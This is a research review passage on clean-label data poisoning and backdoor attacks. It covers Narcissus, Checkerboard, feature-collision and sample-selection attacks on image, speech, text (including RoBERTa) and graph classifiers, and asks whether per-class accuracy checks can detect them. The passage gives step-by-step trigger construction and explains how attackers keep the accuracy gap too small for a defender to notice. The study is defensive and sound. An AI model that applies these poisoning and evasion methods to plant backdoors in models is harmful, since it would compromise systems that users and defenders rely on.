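An attacker can compensate for a low poison ratio with a stronger signal. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) successfully attacked traffic-sign models by altering 80% of the target class with a sine wave of strength 60, three times the strength that Barni and colleagues used in training. A stronger signal is easier for a person to see. It could also widen the gap, because the network would learn less from the real features of the altered images. A low poison ratio therefore does not guarantee a small gap, even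 on an easy task.

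## Under a tenth of the class poisoned: attacks that leave no usable gap

Zeng and colleagues designed their attack, Narcissus, to work with very little poison. On CIFAR-10 it altered 25 of the 5,000 training images of birds. When Huang and colleagues deleted 20% of their training images, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In proportion, losing those 25 images would lower accuracy by about 0.03 points, which is less than one misclassified bird in a test set of 1,000. A defender checking ten classes can detect only a drop of about 2.9 points or more, even with a paired test. There is therefore little reason to expect a gap, provided that an attack can succeed with so few images.

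### A trigger that resembles the class

Older clean-label attacks use an arbitrary trigger, such as a patch in the corner of the image, and need many poisoned images to teach it to the model. Narcissus instead uses a pattern that a network already treats as a sign of the target class. The attacker makes it in four steps:

1. Train a stand-in network, called a surrogate, on public images of other things, then train it briefly on images of the target class. For the attack on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Tiny-ImageNet as the public images and made sure that the two datasets had no classes in common.
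2. Starting from a blank pattern, adjust it over a thousand small steps until the surrogate is as confident as possible that any target-class image with the pattern belongs to the target class.
3. Add the finished pattern to a few training images of the target class and keep their labels.
4. To use the backdoor later, add the same pattern to any image at three times the strength.

The second step solves

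$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 16} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate and $L$ is the loss. The limit means that no colour value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255.

Zeng and colleagues describe the pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. It makes an image more bird-like instead of pushing it across the boundary between birds and one other class. That direction depends mostly on the birds, which would explain why the attacker needs no images from the other classes in the victim's dataset. It should also carry over to networks the attacker has never seen. In tests with three kinds of network as surrogate and victim, the attack succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time across all nine pairings, and accuracy on birds stayed above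 93%.

The resemblance is probably not enough without the poisoned images. The paper lists a success rate of 0.44% for the clean model but does not specify the trigger.

### Accuracy on birds

Zeng and colleagues compared Narcissus with other attacks that altered the same number of images. They reported overall accuracy and accuracy on birds, so the gap can be calculated. The rows marked "wrong labels" are dirty-label attacks.

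| CIFAR-10 model, 25 images altered | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on birds | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.44 | 95.59 | 93.60 | 2.2 | n/a |
| BadNets, correct labels | 2.60 | 94.28 | 92.26 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Blend, correct labels | 1.40 | 94.67 | 92.10 | 2.9 | +0.6 |
| Label-consistent | 3.21 | 95.42 | 93.80 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Hidden trigger | 4.87 | 95.53 | 93.60 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
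| Sleeper Agent | 6.00 | 95.34 | 93.80 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| BadNets, wrong labels | 88.12 | 94.81 | 93.60 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Blend, wrong labels | 77.99 | 94.90 | 93.70 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Narcissus | 97.36 | 95.20 | 94.10 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

Narcissus was the most successful attack and had the smallest gap, one point below the clean model's. Accuracy on birds rose by half a point, while the other nine classes lost about half a point on average. A defender looking for a class whose accuracy had dropped would have no reason to inspect the bird class.

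The two dirty-label attacks, which also succeeded, have the next smallest gaps. Chance is a more likely explanation than a working backdoor helping the target class. Zeng and colleagues tested defences on another Narcissus model with the same amount of poison. It scored 95.34% overall and 93.44% on birds, and the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time. Its gap was 2.1 points, almost the same as the clean model's.

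Differences in overall accuracy also call for caution. Zeng and colleagues write that overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by no more than 0.39%. It fell by exactly that much under Narcissus, but by 1.31 points under BadNets with correct labels and by 0.69 to 0.92 points under three other attacks.

A 1.31-point drop in accuracy seems too large to come from 25 correctly labelled images out of 50,000, since the best and worst of Jordan's 60,000 clean runs were only 1.4 points apart. Some of these models may differ from the clean one in something besides the poison, such as the training code. If so, a change of a point or less in the gap is very weak evidence about the poison.

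### Steps of one test image

Narcissus also worked on the other two datasets that Zeng and colleagues tried. Each pair of accuracy figures gives the clean model first and the poisoned model second.

| Dataset | Altered images | Target-class poison ratio | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.5% | 97.36 | 95.59 / 95.20 | 93.60 / 94.10 |
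| PubFig | 3 | About 2% | 99.89 | 93.64 / 93.28 | 96.87 / 95.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 10% | 85.81 | 64.82 / 64.65 | 70.00 / 70.00 |

Poisoning three photographs of one person was enough for the attack to succeed on PubFig. Zeng and colleagues suggest that faces vary less than the objects in the other datasets, which makes it easier to find a pattern that strongly indicates one class. PubFig's images are also larger, so the attacker has more pixels to modify.

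Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images of bullfrogs, and PubFig has only 32 of its target. One image therefore changes accuracy by 2 points on Tiny-ImageNet and about 3 on PubFig, which is too coarse to show moderate damage. On Tiny-ImageNet, the clean model and all eight poisoned ones recognised 34, 35 or 36 bullfrogs. The model poisoned by the Blend attack with correct labels scored highest, and that attack succeeded only 0.52% of the time. On PubFig, nearly all the models recognised 30, 31 or 32 images.

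Most of the target-class accuracies look like results from single models, although the caption says every result is an average of three runs. Such averages should fall between the one-image steps about two thirds of the time, but none of the nine values on Tiny-ImageNet does, and only one on CIFAR-10 does. The one exception on PubFig is the 95.62% for Narcissus, which three runs on 32 images cannot produce. Five runs could, with 153 correct answers out of 160.

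In both datasets, the target class was also easier than average before poisoning. If every class has the same number of test images, the gap went from −3.3 to −2.4 points on PubFig and from −5.2 to −5.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker altered a tenth of the class, so a small drop in that class's accuracy is plausible, but 50 test images per class are too few to detect it.

### A smoother trigger and more poison

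The ordinary Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine detail, so a detector that looks for unusual high-frequency patterns can easily find the poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues therefore made a version with only smooth, gradual changes. They altered 400 bird images, which is 8% of the class and 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and compared the result with Smooth, an earlier trigger of the same kind.

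| CIFAR-10 model, 0.8% of the set poisoned | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on birds | Mean of other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.44 | 95.59 | 93.60 | 95.8 | 2.2 |
| Smooth, correct labels | 12.71 | 94.70 | 91.30 | 95.1 | 3.8 |
| Smooth, wrong labels | 90.13 | 95.10 | 93.50 | 95.3 | 1.8 |
| Adapted Narcissus | 90.30 | 93.16 | 91.30 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Both clean-label attacks lowered accuracy on birds by 2.3 points. This drop is larger than the half point expected from losing 8% of the images, but it is only about two standard errors, which is too small to stand out when a defender checks ten classes.

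The two models differ in their accuracy on the other nine classes. With the adapted Narcissus trigger, accuracy on them fell by 2.4 points on average, so the gap was slightly smaller than the clean model's. With the Smooth trigger, it fell much less, and the gap grew to 3.8 points. A defender who ranked these models by their gaps would consider the failed attack the most suspicious and the working backdoor less suspicious than the clean model.

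Overall accuracy would be the better clue here. The adapted Narcissus model made 243 more errors than the clean one on 10,000 test images, and only 23 of them were on birds. Two clean runs of the same network typically differ by about 20. A confusion matrix would show how the other 220 errors were distributed. The smooth trigger may look like something common in photographs, such as a change of light across the sky, and the model may have begun to classify other objects as birds. In that case the extra errors would appear in the column for images classified as birds, which the gap doesn't measure.

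### Other teams' results with Narcissus

Other researchers have had mixed success with Narcissus. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) reports a success rate of 56.16%, averaged over three attacks with 25 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the attack succeeded only 0.53% of the time with 20 images.

The conditions in that comparison were harder for the attack. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of at most 10 levels in training and 15 in testing, compared with 16 and 48 in the original experiments. The tighter limits probably don't explain the whole difference, because Zeng and colleagues still reported about 31% success with 25 images and a training limit of only 2 levels. The choice of class may also matter, since Yang and colleagues targeted planes instead of birds.

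*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper, reports a much more successful attack using more poison. With 10% of the target class altered, or 500 images, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time and overall accuracy was 95.21%. The paper gives no target-class accuracy. If the attack does need 500 images instead of 25, the deletion experiment suggests that target-class accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points, still well below what a defender could detect.

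### A trigger unlike any photograph

A trigger does not have to resemble the target class to work with a handful of images. Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for the pattern that differs most from the ordinary variation between photographs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values, which records how they vary together, their aim is to maximise

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta,$$

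with every value of the pattern $\delta$ between −1 and 1. A pattern scores highly if photographs seldom vary in that way.

The attacker does not need any photographs to estimate $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues assumed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and used the same pattern for all three colours. The task then becomes to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

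where $g_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Both sums are largest when each pixel changes as much as the limit allows and in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The solution is a chessboard with squares one pixel wide, which gives the attack its name, Checkerboard.

The mathematics shows only that the pattern is unusual, so experiments are needed to test whether a network will learn it. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a 95.72% success rate with 20 altered images of planes (0.4% of the class) and 74.41% with just one. The average over all ten possible target classes, with 20 altered images each, was 93.04%.

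The main results don't include target-class accuracy. Overall accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for the clean model. Models poisoned by the other attacks in the comparison were also more accurate than the clean model, even when the attack almost never succeeded. Twenty altered images are unlikely to improve a model, so the clean model may again differ from the others in some way besides the poisoning.

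Comparing results at different amounts of poison avoids this problem because the comparison does not depend on the clean model. Yang and colleagues raised the number of altered images from 20 to 100 for a small vision transformer, a different type of network. The attack's success rate rose from 36% to 54%, while overall accuracy fell from 83.81% to 83.72%. If accuracy on the other classes did not change, the target class lost at most 0.9 points.

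The attack succeeded 96.39% of the time on CIFAR-100 with a tenth of the target class altered. Overall accuracy was 0.12 points below the clean model's, which could be chance or a 12-point loss in the target class.

### Attacks on a single test image

Some clean-label attacks have no trigger and aim to change the model's answer for one particular image. In the 2018 paper by Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker might want the model to classify a certain photograph of a plane as a frog. The attacker starts with a photograph of a frog, $b$, and looks for a new image that solves

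$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the photograph of the plane and $f$ gives a network's internal features for an image. The second term keeps the result looking like the frog, so a person would label it "frog". The first term makes the network see it as similar to the plane. When the victim trains a model on this image, the model has to extend its idea of a frog to include it, and the nearby plane may end up on the same side of the boundary.

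In this example, frogs are both the altered class and the target class. Shafahi and colleagues call this the base class and use "target" for the image under attack. If the altered images harmed their own class at all, accuracy on frogs would fall. But the misclassified photograph is of a plane, and other planes close to the shifted boundary could also be misclassified. A defender would have to check both classes, which in practice means checking every class.

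In the experiment on dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a pretrained network. They attacked each of the 1,099 test images in turn, with one poisoned training image per attack, and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average, or about two extra errors, one of which was presumably the attacked image. The largest fall was 0.4 points, or four to five extra errors. Even if all of those errors were on fish, accuracy on fish would have dropped by only about 1.1 points.

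The perfect success rate was partly due to the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed because the early layers changed until the network processed the altered frog like an ordinary frog again. They then tried to make the model classify a bird as a dog, using about 50 poisoned images that each contained a faint copy of the image under attack. This worked about 60% of the time. They added the poisoned images without removing any clean ones, so the dog class lost no useful examples.

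Newer attacks succeed more often. Bullseye Polytope centres the poisoned images around the attacked image in the network's feature space. Gradient matching works like the Sleeper Agent attack, but targets one image instead of images with a trigger. Han and colleagues tested both attacks and the feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues, using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (10% of a class). Each table cell gives attack success followed by overall accuracy, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets.

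| Attack | Changes up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels | Up to 22 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15% / 94.60 | 25% / 94.56 | 35% / 94.55 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% / 94.57 | 100% / 94.58 | 95% / 94.58 |
| Gradient matching | 75% / 94.87 | 95% / 94.86 | 100% / 94.91 |

Altering the images more strongly made two of the attacks more successful, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The largest fall, 0.05 points for feature collision, would be a half-point fall in the altered class if all of it came from that class. The table has no unpoisoned model for comparison, so it cannot show how altering the 500 images at all affected accuracy.

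Han and colleagues explain why a poisoned model can look normal when a defender monitors its overall accuracy. An attack on a single image changes the answer for only one input, and a backdoor does nothing on test images without the trigger. Both reasons also apply to the accuracy of a single class. Neither accounts for the unintended side effects of heavy poisoning, but these are too small to help the defender when less than a tenth of the class is altered.

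In a more heavily poisoned case from the same paper, Han and colleagues used 250 poisoned Tiny-ImageNet images, half of a 500-image class. Overall accuracy was 61.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.47 points between poisoned datasets. Even if the model had failed on the entire class, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

### Checking images instead of classes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, go further and write that attacks on single images "leave no footprint at the distribution level". They start from this claim and measure attack success, not accuracy on the altered class. They recommend finding the test images that are easiest to attack and giving those extra protection.

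One experiment used gradient matching, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, to attack 100 test images of planes. Each of the nine other classes was tried as the target, and each attack was repeated eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials, while 17% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials.

To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly along the way:

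$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_{m,n}(x)=y],$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $N$ is the number of epochs and $f_{m,n}$ is model $m$ after epoch $n$. EPA stands for "ergodic prediction accuracy". Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 planes with the lowest scores and 47.28% on the 50 with the highest. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because clean models already misclassify some of the low-scoring images.

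Attacks on vulnerable images can also succeed with very little poison. For ten low-scoring photographs of dogs, attacks succeeded 66% of the time when 0.1% of the training set, or about 50 images, was poisoned. If all 50 come from one class, they make up 1% of it. A successful attack on one of those photographs would lower accuracy on the dog class by 0.1 percentage points, and only if the defender's test set included that photograph.

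The score requires a clean dataset and many training runs, and a defender with both could also train plenty of reference models. It did not reliably predict vulnerability on Tiny-ImageNet, where gradient matching sometimes had its lowest success rate on the lowest-scoring images. Xu and colleagues think that 500 training images per class were too few for the models to learn the classes well, so the models' predictions during training were too erratic to be useful.

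## Attacks on selected hard examples, on every class, or with damage to other classes

An attacker who selects the most useful training images can alter fewer of them, which should do less damage to the target class. An attacker can also poison every class so that none stands out. Some attacks also lower accuracy in classes the attacker did not alter.

### Choosing hard images

In *Wicked Oddities*, the attacker supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model. The attacker adds an ordinary trigger only to the most unusual images in that class. These are harder to classify by their natural features than, say, a typical photograph of a plane, which resembles thousands of others, so the model relies more on the trigger.

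One way to find the odd images is to run the whole class through a pretrained network and measure how far each image is from its nearest neighbours:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\cos\big(g(x),\,g(x_i)\big)\right),$$

where $g$ gives the network's internal features, $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the $k$ most similar images in the class, and $k$ is usually 50. The attacker alters the images with the highest scores. Another way is to train a surrogate network on the class together with unrelated images, then choose the images with the highest loss.

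The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with planes as the target class and hard images selected using an ordinary pretrained classifier. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last gives overall clean accuracy with the SIG trigger.

| | Random images, 5% of class | Random images, 20% | Hard images, 5% | Hard images, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 30.81 | 78.28 | 90.01 | 99.26 |
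| Blend | 28.94 | 44.26 | 47.68 | 67.81 |
| SIG | 50.28 | 78.45 | 81.65 | 90.49 |
| Clean accuracy (SIG) | 94.69 | 94.59 | 94.93 | 94.34 |

For all three triggers, altering hard images that made up 5% of the class worked better than altering a random 20%. The advantage was smaller on VGG19, another image-recognition network, where the attacker had to alter 10% of the class using hard images to beat a random 20%. Selecting hard images helped only modestly on traffic signs.

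Choosing hard examples also makes Narcissus more effective. With 25 altered CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 89.65% of the time when the images were hard, 56.16% when they were random, and 13.06% when they were easy. This may be one reason why teams have reported such different success rates for it.

The same idea works for speech. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that interprets voice commands so that it would classify "activate" as "deactivate" whenever a car horn sounded. They distorted recordings of "deactivate" commands so that a similar model would misclassify them as "activate", added the horn and kept the correct label.

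With 5% of the eligible recordings altered, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time when those recordings were chosen at random and 79.5% when they were the ones closest to being misheard. In one run, altering 1.5% was enough for 99.3% success, but below about 2.5% the results were erratic, varying from less than 25% to nearly 100%.

### Do hard images matter more to the class?

Altering fewer images should reduce the damage to the class, but each hard image may contribute more to accuracy than an average one. Unusual planes, for example, help a model distinguish planes from birds and ships. *Wicked Oddities* cites work by Sorscher and colleagues, who discarded 20% to 30% of ImageNet with a negligible loss of accuracy by keeping the hard images. If the discarded images contributed nothing, the remaining ones were worth 1.25 to 1.43 average images each. The hardest 5% may not be as useful,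 because some may be blurred or mislabelled, and a model might do just as well without those.

Suppose that a hard image contributes as much to learning the class as $h$ average ones, and that the trigger removes that contribution. Altering hard images that make up a share $\alpha$ of the class then does as much damage as deleting a share $h\alpha$ of the class at random. An attacker who switches from 20% random images to 5% hard ones does less damage if $h$ is below 4.

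The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of $h$. Raising the altered share of the class from 5% to 20% lowered overall accuracy by 0.10 points with random images and by an average of 0.32 points across the four methods for choosing hard ones. If all the loss was in the target class, that class lost 1.0 and 3.2 points respectively. Judging by the results of the deletion experiment by Huang and colleagues, a 3.2-point loss would make a hard image worth about two and a half average ones.

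This estimate is very uncertain, because two clean runs can easily differ by 0.2 points overall. On VGG19, accuracy with random images rose by a point as the poison increased. The uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that selection probably makes the gap smaller for a given rate of attack success. If 5% of the class is poisoned, each hard image would have to affect accuracy as much as about nine average ones to cause a drop of 2.9 points, the smallest that a defender could reliably detect with a paired test on ten classes.

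Any damage would probably fall mostly on unusual test images, because the model has lost unusual training images. To look for it, a defender could score the test images the same way and compare models on the most unusual ones. *Wicked Oddities* reports only overall clean accuracy, so its results don't show whether this would work.

### When there are only two classes

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) used sample selection to attack models that classified film reviews as positive or negative (the IMDB and SST2 datasets) and comments as hateful or clean (HateSpeech). The triggers included odd words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, and a rewrite in a biblical style. By default, the attack altered 2% of the training set, which is 4% of the target class if the two classes are equal in size.

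The paper's best method picks the texts to which a surrogate model assigns the lowest target-class probability. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, it raised the average attack success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%. For one attack on IMDB, the rate rose from 6.5% to 93.9%.

With two classes, the target-class accuracy gap is simply the difference between them:

$$G_t = A_o - A_t = -G_o,$$

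where $o$ is the other class. If the gap grows, the target class may have got worse or the other class may have got better. Suppose a model scores 93% on both positive and negative reviews, and then becomes slightly more reluctant to call a review positive. It might now score 90% on positive reviews and 96% on negative ones. The gap has grown by 6 points, but overall accuracy is unchanged and the model may understand reviews as well as before.

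The defender therefore has to compare both accuracies with those of a reference model. If the model has failed to learn the target class, it should lose more accuracy there than it gains in the other class. A backdoor could also shift the gap in the other direction. The paper mentions the trigger sentence "I watched this movie", which might well appear in a real review. If the model has learned to associate that sentence with positive reviews, it will misclassify some ordinary negative reviews, and the positive class will look better by comparison.

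An advantage of having only two classes is that each can have many test examples. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so a change of about 0.9 points in the accuracy gap from one model to another would be statistically significant. SST2 has 1,821 test sentences, so the change would need to be about 3.8 points. These figures ignore variation between training runs, which can be extreme.

That variation appears in the results for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on HateSpeech. Overall accuracy is exactly 86.0% in 13 of the 16 results Kirci and Gursoy list, and in 11 of those 13 the attack never succeeded. The simplest explanation is that the model put every comment into the non-target class, which would then make up 86% of the test set. Accuracy on the target class would be zero and the gap would be 100 points, although overall accuracy was only 4.5 points below the clean model's 90.5%.

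The likely cause is failed training. One RoBERTa model on each of the review datasets also had an attack success rate of zero, with overall accuracy of 50.0% and 49.9%, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer on two equal classes. A per-class check would catch all these failures, but the models it flagged would be ones in which the backdoor did not work.

In one of the 13, overall accuracy was again 86.0%, but the attack succeeded every time. This model may have predicted the target class only when the trigger was present. If so, a working backdoor had the largest possible gap after the attacker altered about 14% of the class. This is the paper's clearest evidence of a gap alongside a successful attack, though the gap may be due more to unstable training than to the poison.

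The uneven class sizes in HateSpeech also affect what share of the target class was poisoned. In one experiment, Kirci and Gursoy raised the overall poison ratio to 10%, and overall accuracy stayed around 90% on all three datasets. If the target class is 14% of the HateSpeech training set, the attacker had altered about 71% of that class. A 9-point fall in accuracy in that class, like the one for birds in Zeng and colleagues' work, would have lowered overall accuracy by only 1.3 points.

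Similar imbalances occur in research on graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses one dataset with 400 graphs in the target class and 1,600 in the other. It measures damage by the drop in overall accuracy. If the test set has the same mix, a 10-point fall in target-class accuracy would add only 2 points to that drop.

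### Poisoning every class

Most backdoor attacks have one target class. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes every class a target, so the attacker can choose any output by using the matching trigger. It trains a network to generate a faint noise pattern for each image and class. The pattern has to carry stronger signs of the class than the image itself does, and patterns for the same class have to resemble one another. The attacker adds these patterns to a few images in every class without changing any labels.

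One version of the attack trains the generator on distorted images of each class, and works best when the attacker knows the victim's type of network. The other version starts with images from the wrong classes and learns to change them so that a network classifies them as the intended class. This version works better on unfamiliar models.

The attacker altered 0.4% of the training set, spread evenly over the classes, so the target-class ratio is also 0.4%, or 20 images in each CIFAR-10 class. In the main tests on three datasets, both versions of the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 87.22%, and the two poisoned models scored 1.21 and 1.19 points lower. With VGG19, accuracy fell by 0.29 and 0.50 points.

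Comparing classes is of little use here. If class $c$ loses $d_c$ points and the average loss over all $k$ classes is $\bar d$, the change in its gap is

$$\Delta G_c = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(d_c - \bar d).$$

When an attack lowers accuracy by the same amount in every class, the gaps between classes don't change. Even a perfect reference model then helps only if the defender compares accuracies directly instead of comparing gaps.

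Overall accuracy is then the more sensitive test. A loss of 1.21 points is far too small to detect in a class with 1,000 test images, but over all 10,000 it is about 2.5 standard errors, which is enough to detect if the defender makes only one comparison. Even then, the poison might not be the cause. Deleting 0.4% of the training images should lower accuracy by only about 0.02 points, and the loss varied a great deal between networks. With a ResNet-50, the second version of the attack lowered accuracy by 0.04 points.

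Yin and colleagues write that EBBA, a defence that looks for a class with an unusually high score in the model's output, is bound to fail because every class is a target. The same applies to any defence that looks for one odd class.

An attacker cannot get this result simply by repeating an existing attack for each class. When Yin and colleagues tried that, the average success rate was 11.13% with Narcissus and 15.3% with COMBAT, another clean-label attack. They reported the attack success rate for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but clean accuracy only overall, so it is unclear whether the classes lost equal amounts of accuracy.

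### When the other classes lose accuracy

Poison in one class can also make a model worse at recognising the others. Smutny (2025), at Virginia Tech, measured this in an appendix to a study of poison detection, using a small network trained on 500 images of each MNIST digit and tested on 250 of each. Smutny varied the number of poisoned images and the strength of the distortion, trained three models for each combination, and plotted average accuracy separately for the target class and the other classes.

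More poison and stronger distortion lowered overall accuracy and made the attack more successful. Accuracy fell steadily on the other digits but unevenly on the target digit. A defender looking for one class that had become less accurate than the rest could easily have missed the attack, since the gap shrinks whenever the other classes lose more accuracy than the target.

The difference between "unevenly" and "steadily" may be partly due to sample size. The target digit had 250 test images and the other nine had 2,250 in total, so their average should have a standard error only a third as large. That would make their line smoother, but it would not explain why it fell. One possible reason for the fall is class imbalance. If Smutny added the poisoned images to the 500 clean ones instead of replacing some of them, the target class became the largest, and the model would tend to predict it in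 doubtful cases. The results cover only one kind of distortion on very simple images, and Smutny warns that others would need separate tests.

Other experiments by Yu and colleagues give stronger evidence of damage to other classes. They poisoned 400 CIFAR-100 images, which is 0.8% of the training set and 80% of the target class. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, and overall accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. The target class makes up 1% of the test set, so it can account for at most one point of the drop. Even allowing for rounding, the other 99 classes must account for at least two points. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the other classes also fell by about two points when the team altered 10% of the plane images, but it did not fall when they altered 20%.

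The trigger, which combines adversarial noise with a shortcut pattern of the kind used in unlearnable data, may explain this. The noise differs from image to image and could blur the boundary between the target class and several others. A difference in how the clean and poisoned models were trained could also be the cause.

If a model has started to put other things into the target class, the defender can measure that directly:

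$$F_t = \Pr[\,f(x)=t \mid y\neq t\,].$$

The attack success rate without the trigger is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. A clean CIFAR-10 model with 94% accuracy makes 600 errors on the test set, so it wrongly assigns about 60 images to each class on average. If each of the other nine classes lost 2 points of accuracy to the target class, the images wrongly assigned to the target class would rise from about 60 to 240, which is much easier to see than nine 2-point drops.

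Smutny's main proposal was to inspect the images with a discriminator, the part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to tell real images from those made by the network's generator. Smutny trained a discriminator on 1,000 clean images of one digit and used it to judge new images of that digit. It caught every poisoned image once the distortion strength reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit.

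The drawback was constant false alarms. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, so about half of all clean images would be wrongly flagged if the scores are spread evenly around it.

### Who reports target-class accuracy

Yu and colleagues are among the few who followed the recommendation to publish target-class accuracy with their main results. They altered 6%, 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's plane images and tried the 10% ratio on three kinds of network. The attack succeeded between 86% and 94% of the time. Accuracy on planes fell by one or two points in every case, and the gap changed by between −1.1 and +2.2 points, with the largest increase at the 20% ratio. All the figures are rounded to whole percentages, so each change could be off by up to two points.

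Physical triggers show how much is missing when a paper leaves this figure out. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) uses real objects as triggers. In one test, the model recognises a person wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as somebody else. As in the Sleeper Agent attack, the training images never show the trigger, and the attacker instead adds faint noise to photographs of the target person.

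The attacker altered 10% of the target class, or about 30 images. When the victim retrained the whole network, the version of the attack that worked best overall succeeded 99.1% of the time with sunglasses as the trigger and 100% with a fake beard. In a harder task with photographs of cats, it succeeded 75.3% of the time with a tennis ball and 61.5% with a phone.

Dao and colleagues left clean accuracy out of their results because it fell by less than 2% in every test. The altered images were 10% of the target class and 0.23% to 0.29% of the training set, so the class made up only 2.3% to 2.9% of the training data. If the test set had the same mix, a 2-point overall loss confined to the target class would lower that class's accuracy by 69 to 87 points. The published figure does not rule out damage on that scale, though it is very unlikely with 90% of the class untouched.

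The speech results also leave room for a large drop in accuracy on one class. Li Xinyuan and colleagues report that their clean models got between 0.27% and 1.5% of the answers wrong, and that the attacked models stayed in that range. Each command has three answers (an action, an object and a location), so if a tenth of the commands were "deactivate", that action would be one answer in thirty. Its error rate could then rise by 37 points without taking the total out of the range.

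| Study | Data | Share of target class altered | Attack success | Clean accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6% to 20% | 86% to 94% | Overall and target class; target fell 1 to 2 points |
| Smutny | Handwritten digits | Varied | Rose with more poison | Overall, target and other classes; all fell |
| *Wicked Oddities* | Photographs, traffic signs | 5% to 20% in main tests | Up to 99% | Overall |
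| Kirci and Gursoy | Reviews, comments | About 4% for reviews | 68% on average with the best method | Overall |
| Yin and colleagues | Photographs | 0.4% of every class | Above 99% in main tests | Overall |
| Dao and colleagues | Faces, animals | 10% in main tests | 62% to 100% for the best all-round version, whole network retrained | Overall fall of "less than 2%" |
| Li Xinyuan and colleagues | Voice commands | 1.5% in the most efficient attack | 99.3% | Overall error range |

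Only two of these seven studies measured target-class accuracy. The list is not exhaustive, but other recent papers follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues (2026) and Han and colleagues (2026) give overall clean accuracy in their main results. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that nearly all the clean-label attacks it compared lowered clean accuracy on graphs, some severely. That comparison does not break accuracy down by class, although these drops make such a breakdown more useful.

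*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. Like Yin and colleagues, it reports attack success by class, and it concludes that the attack does not affect performance on clean data. A researcher who has already tested each class with the trigger needs only to repeat the test without it to measure clean accuracy by class.

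## Per-class checks as a detector, compared with other defences

Some defences already use per-class errors to detect poisoning, mostly in federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one shared model, each using its own data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few clients, which train it further and send back their changes. The server averages these changes into a new shared model. It cannot inspect the clients' data or, when encryption protects their privacy, their individual changes.

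### Per-class errors in federated learning

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that clients should also test each new model. They expected an honest round of training to change each class's errors only slightly, and a newly inserted backdoor to raise the errors in one or a few classes. Each client that acts as a validator takes these steps:

1. Run the new model and the most recent accepted models on its own labelled data.
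2. For every class $y$, calculate two error rates for each model $f$. The first, $e_{y\to}(f)$, is the share of the data that belongs to class $y$ and that the model misclassifies. The second, $e_{\to y}(f)$, is the share that the model wrongly assigns to class $y$.
3. Calculate how both rates changed from each model $f$ to its successor $f'$:

$$v^{\text{from}}_y = e_{y\to}(f) - e_{y\to}(f'), \qquad v^{\text{to}}_y = e_{\to y}(f) - e_{\to y}(f').$$

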